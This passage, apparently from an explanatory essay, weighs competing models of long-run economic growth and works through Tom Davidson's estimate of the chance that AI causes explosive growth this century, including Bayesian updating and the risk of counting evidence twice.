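Replacing one model with a similar one can change the probability as much as changing the weights does. The growth multiplier model gives a chance of about 51% by 2100. Using it instead of the diffusion model lowers the equal-weight figure for 2100 from 41% to 25%, and the figure in the last row from 65% to 35%. Using a different formula for the growth eras, with a fixed 10% chance of a transition per doubling, raises the equal-weight figure by only three percentage points.

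A wide range of probabilities can still settle some decisions. A precaution that is worthwhile at a 5% chance of takeoff by 2060 is justified under every set of weights in the table, but a plan that makes sense only if takeoff by then is more likely than not is justified under just one.

The weights should also change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights and no takeoff has occurred by 2060. That outcome had a probability of only 15% under the diffusion model, compared with 88% under the growth eras model and 100% under steady growth. The diffusion model's weight should therefore fall from a third to about 7%.

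### Choosing the weights

The historical data are trillions of times as likely under the diffusion model as under a single exponential since 10,000 BCE. That ratio should not affect the weight given to each model, because people who forecast steady growth believe only that it has held for the past century or so and will continue.

Recent misses are more relevant. If GWP in 2026 is 20% above its 2019 level, the result is at about the 14th percentile of the diffusion model's forecast, which is not unusual enough to reject the model. Comparing the model with a rival gives stronger evidence against it. Suppose someone in 2019 had forecast steady growth of 3% a year, with a two-thirds chance that the total rise by 2026 would be between 16% and 30%. A 20% rise is close to the centre of this much narrower forecast, which gives it about eight times the probability density that the diffusion model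 does. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who gave the two models equal weights in 2019 should then favour steady growth by about eight to one.

The factor of eight is only a rough guide, because it depends on the range chosen for the steady forecast. Some of the weight the diffusion model loses could also go to a model that accelerates from the recent growth rate, instead of to steady growth. Such a model would have forecast the past seven years much better than the diffusion model did, and it still leads to takeoff eventually.

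Theory can raise or lower the weights. The hyperbolic equation assumes that higher output leads to a larger population, a link that the demographic transition broke. Davidson assigns about 75% probability to theories in which population growth explains the past century's steady economic growth. A forecaster who accepts these theories should not give the diffusion model much weight just because it fits the historical data, and should base the probability of takeoff mainly on the prospect of AI that could replace workers and researchers.

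Economic statistics could show such a change coming. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of it in American data, using seven tests of patterns such as productivity growth and the share of income going to owners of capital. Five suggested that the economy was not heading for explosive growth, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. Nordhaus's data end in 2014, before the current generation of AI, so the tests now provide weaker evidence about the next few decades than they did then.

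### Using each piece of evidence once

The slowdown since 1960 is especially easy to count twice. A forecaster might switch from the diffusion model to the growth multiplier model because recent growth has been slow, then cut the weight on accelerating growth for the same reason. Switching models already delays the median takeoff by fifty years, so cutting the weight as well requires a separate reason, such as the theory that acceleration requires a growing population.

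Counting evidence about AI twice can also make the probability of early takeoff too high. Someone might give the diffusion model a weight of 30% because AI could restore the old feedback, and then add 20 percentage points to the final answer because AI is advancing quickly. If AI is the reason for the 30% weight, its progress should affect the final answer only through that weight.

Agreement between forecasts can mislead in the same way. Müller and colleagues and Christensen and colleagues both forecast growth of about 2% a year, but the statistical models and the experts' judgments were based on the same century of steady growth. The diffusion model and Hanson's growth eras both imply that growth accelerates over the long run, but they rely on much the same speculative estimates of ancient population. In each case, the second forecast adds much less evidence than an independent one would.

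### Davidson's probability of explosive growth

Davidson reached an overall probability in 2021 by a route that hardly uses the growth curves. He first asked whether AI able to do any job that a person can do remotely would exist by 2080, early enough to affect growth before 2100. He averaged three sources:

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast of when the necessary computing power becomes affordable, as adjusted by Davidson | 50% | 0.70 |
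| Surveys of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| Davidson's estimate from comparable technologies | 15% | 0.15 |

The average is about 45%. He then put the chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth at 80%, and the chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it at 75%. Multiplying the two gives 60%. He also allowed a 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI. The total is

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

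which he rounded to 30%. His definition is stricter than a single year above 30%, because it requires output per person to grow that fast for more than ten years, starting before 2100. He gave about 40% to growth in output per person of less than 1.5% a year, 25% to growth near its recent rate, and 8% to a lasting rise above 5% that stops short of 30%.

Davidson did not consider the 30% robust, and wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. In the main text of his report, he commits only to more than 10%. The structure of the estimate is more useful than the number, since a reader can replace any of the inputs. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, and the input of 45% by 2080 now looks low. Raising it to 90% and keeping the other inputs the same increases the total to 54%.

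Because AI that capable is close to certain, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how it would affect growth. On that question, Davidson's 60% is well above what economists tend to expect. Experts in a 2026 survey expected that if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, annual growth in American GDP would rise to about 4% by 2050. That is roughly double the usual long-run forecasts but within the range of past experience. Even if growth then accelerated along a hyperbolic curve with a scale effect of 0.55, it would not pass 30% until about 2089.

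The two estimates are not directly comparable. AI could surpass people at many tasks while the remaining tasks still hold back growth, whereas Davidson's 60% applies to AI that can do any remote job. A central forecast of 4% is also compatible with a small chance of much faster growth. But the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain, and the experts in the survey disagreed with one another mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. Resolving that disagreement could change the forecast more than any refinement of the historical data. With a 90% chance of such AI by 2080, lowering the chance that it causes explosive growth from 60% to 10% cuts the probability of explosive growth this century from 54% to 9%.
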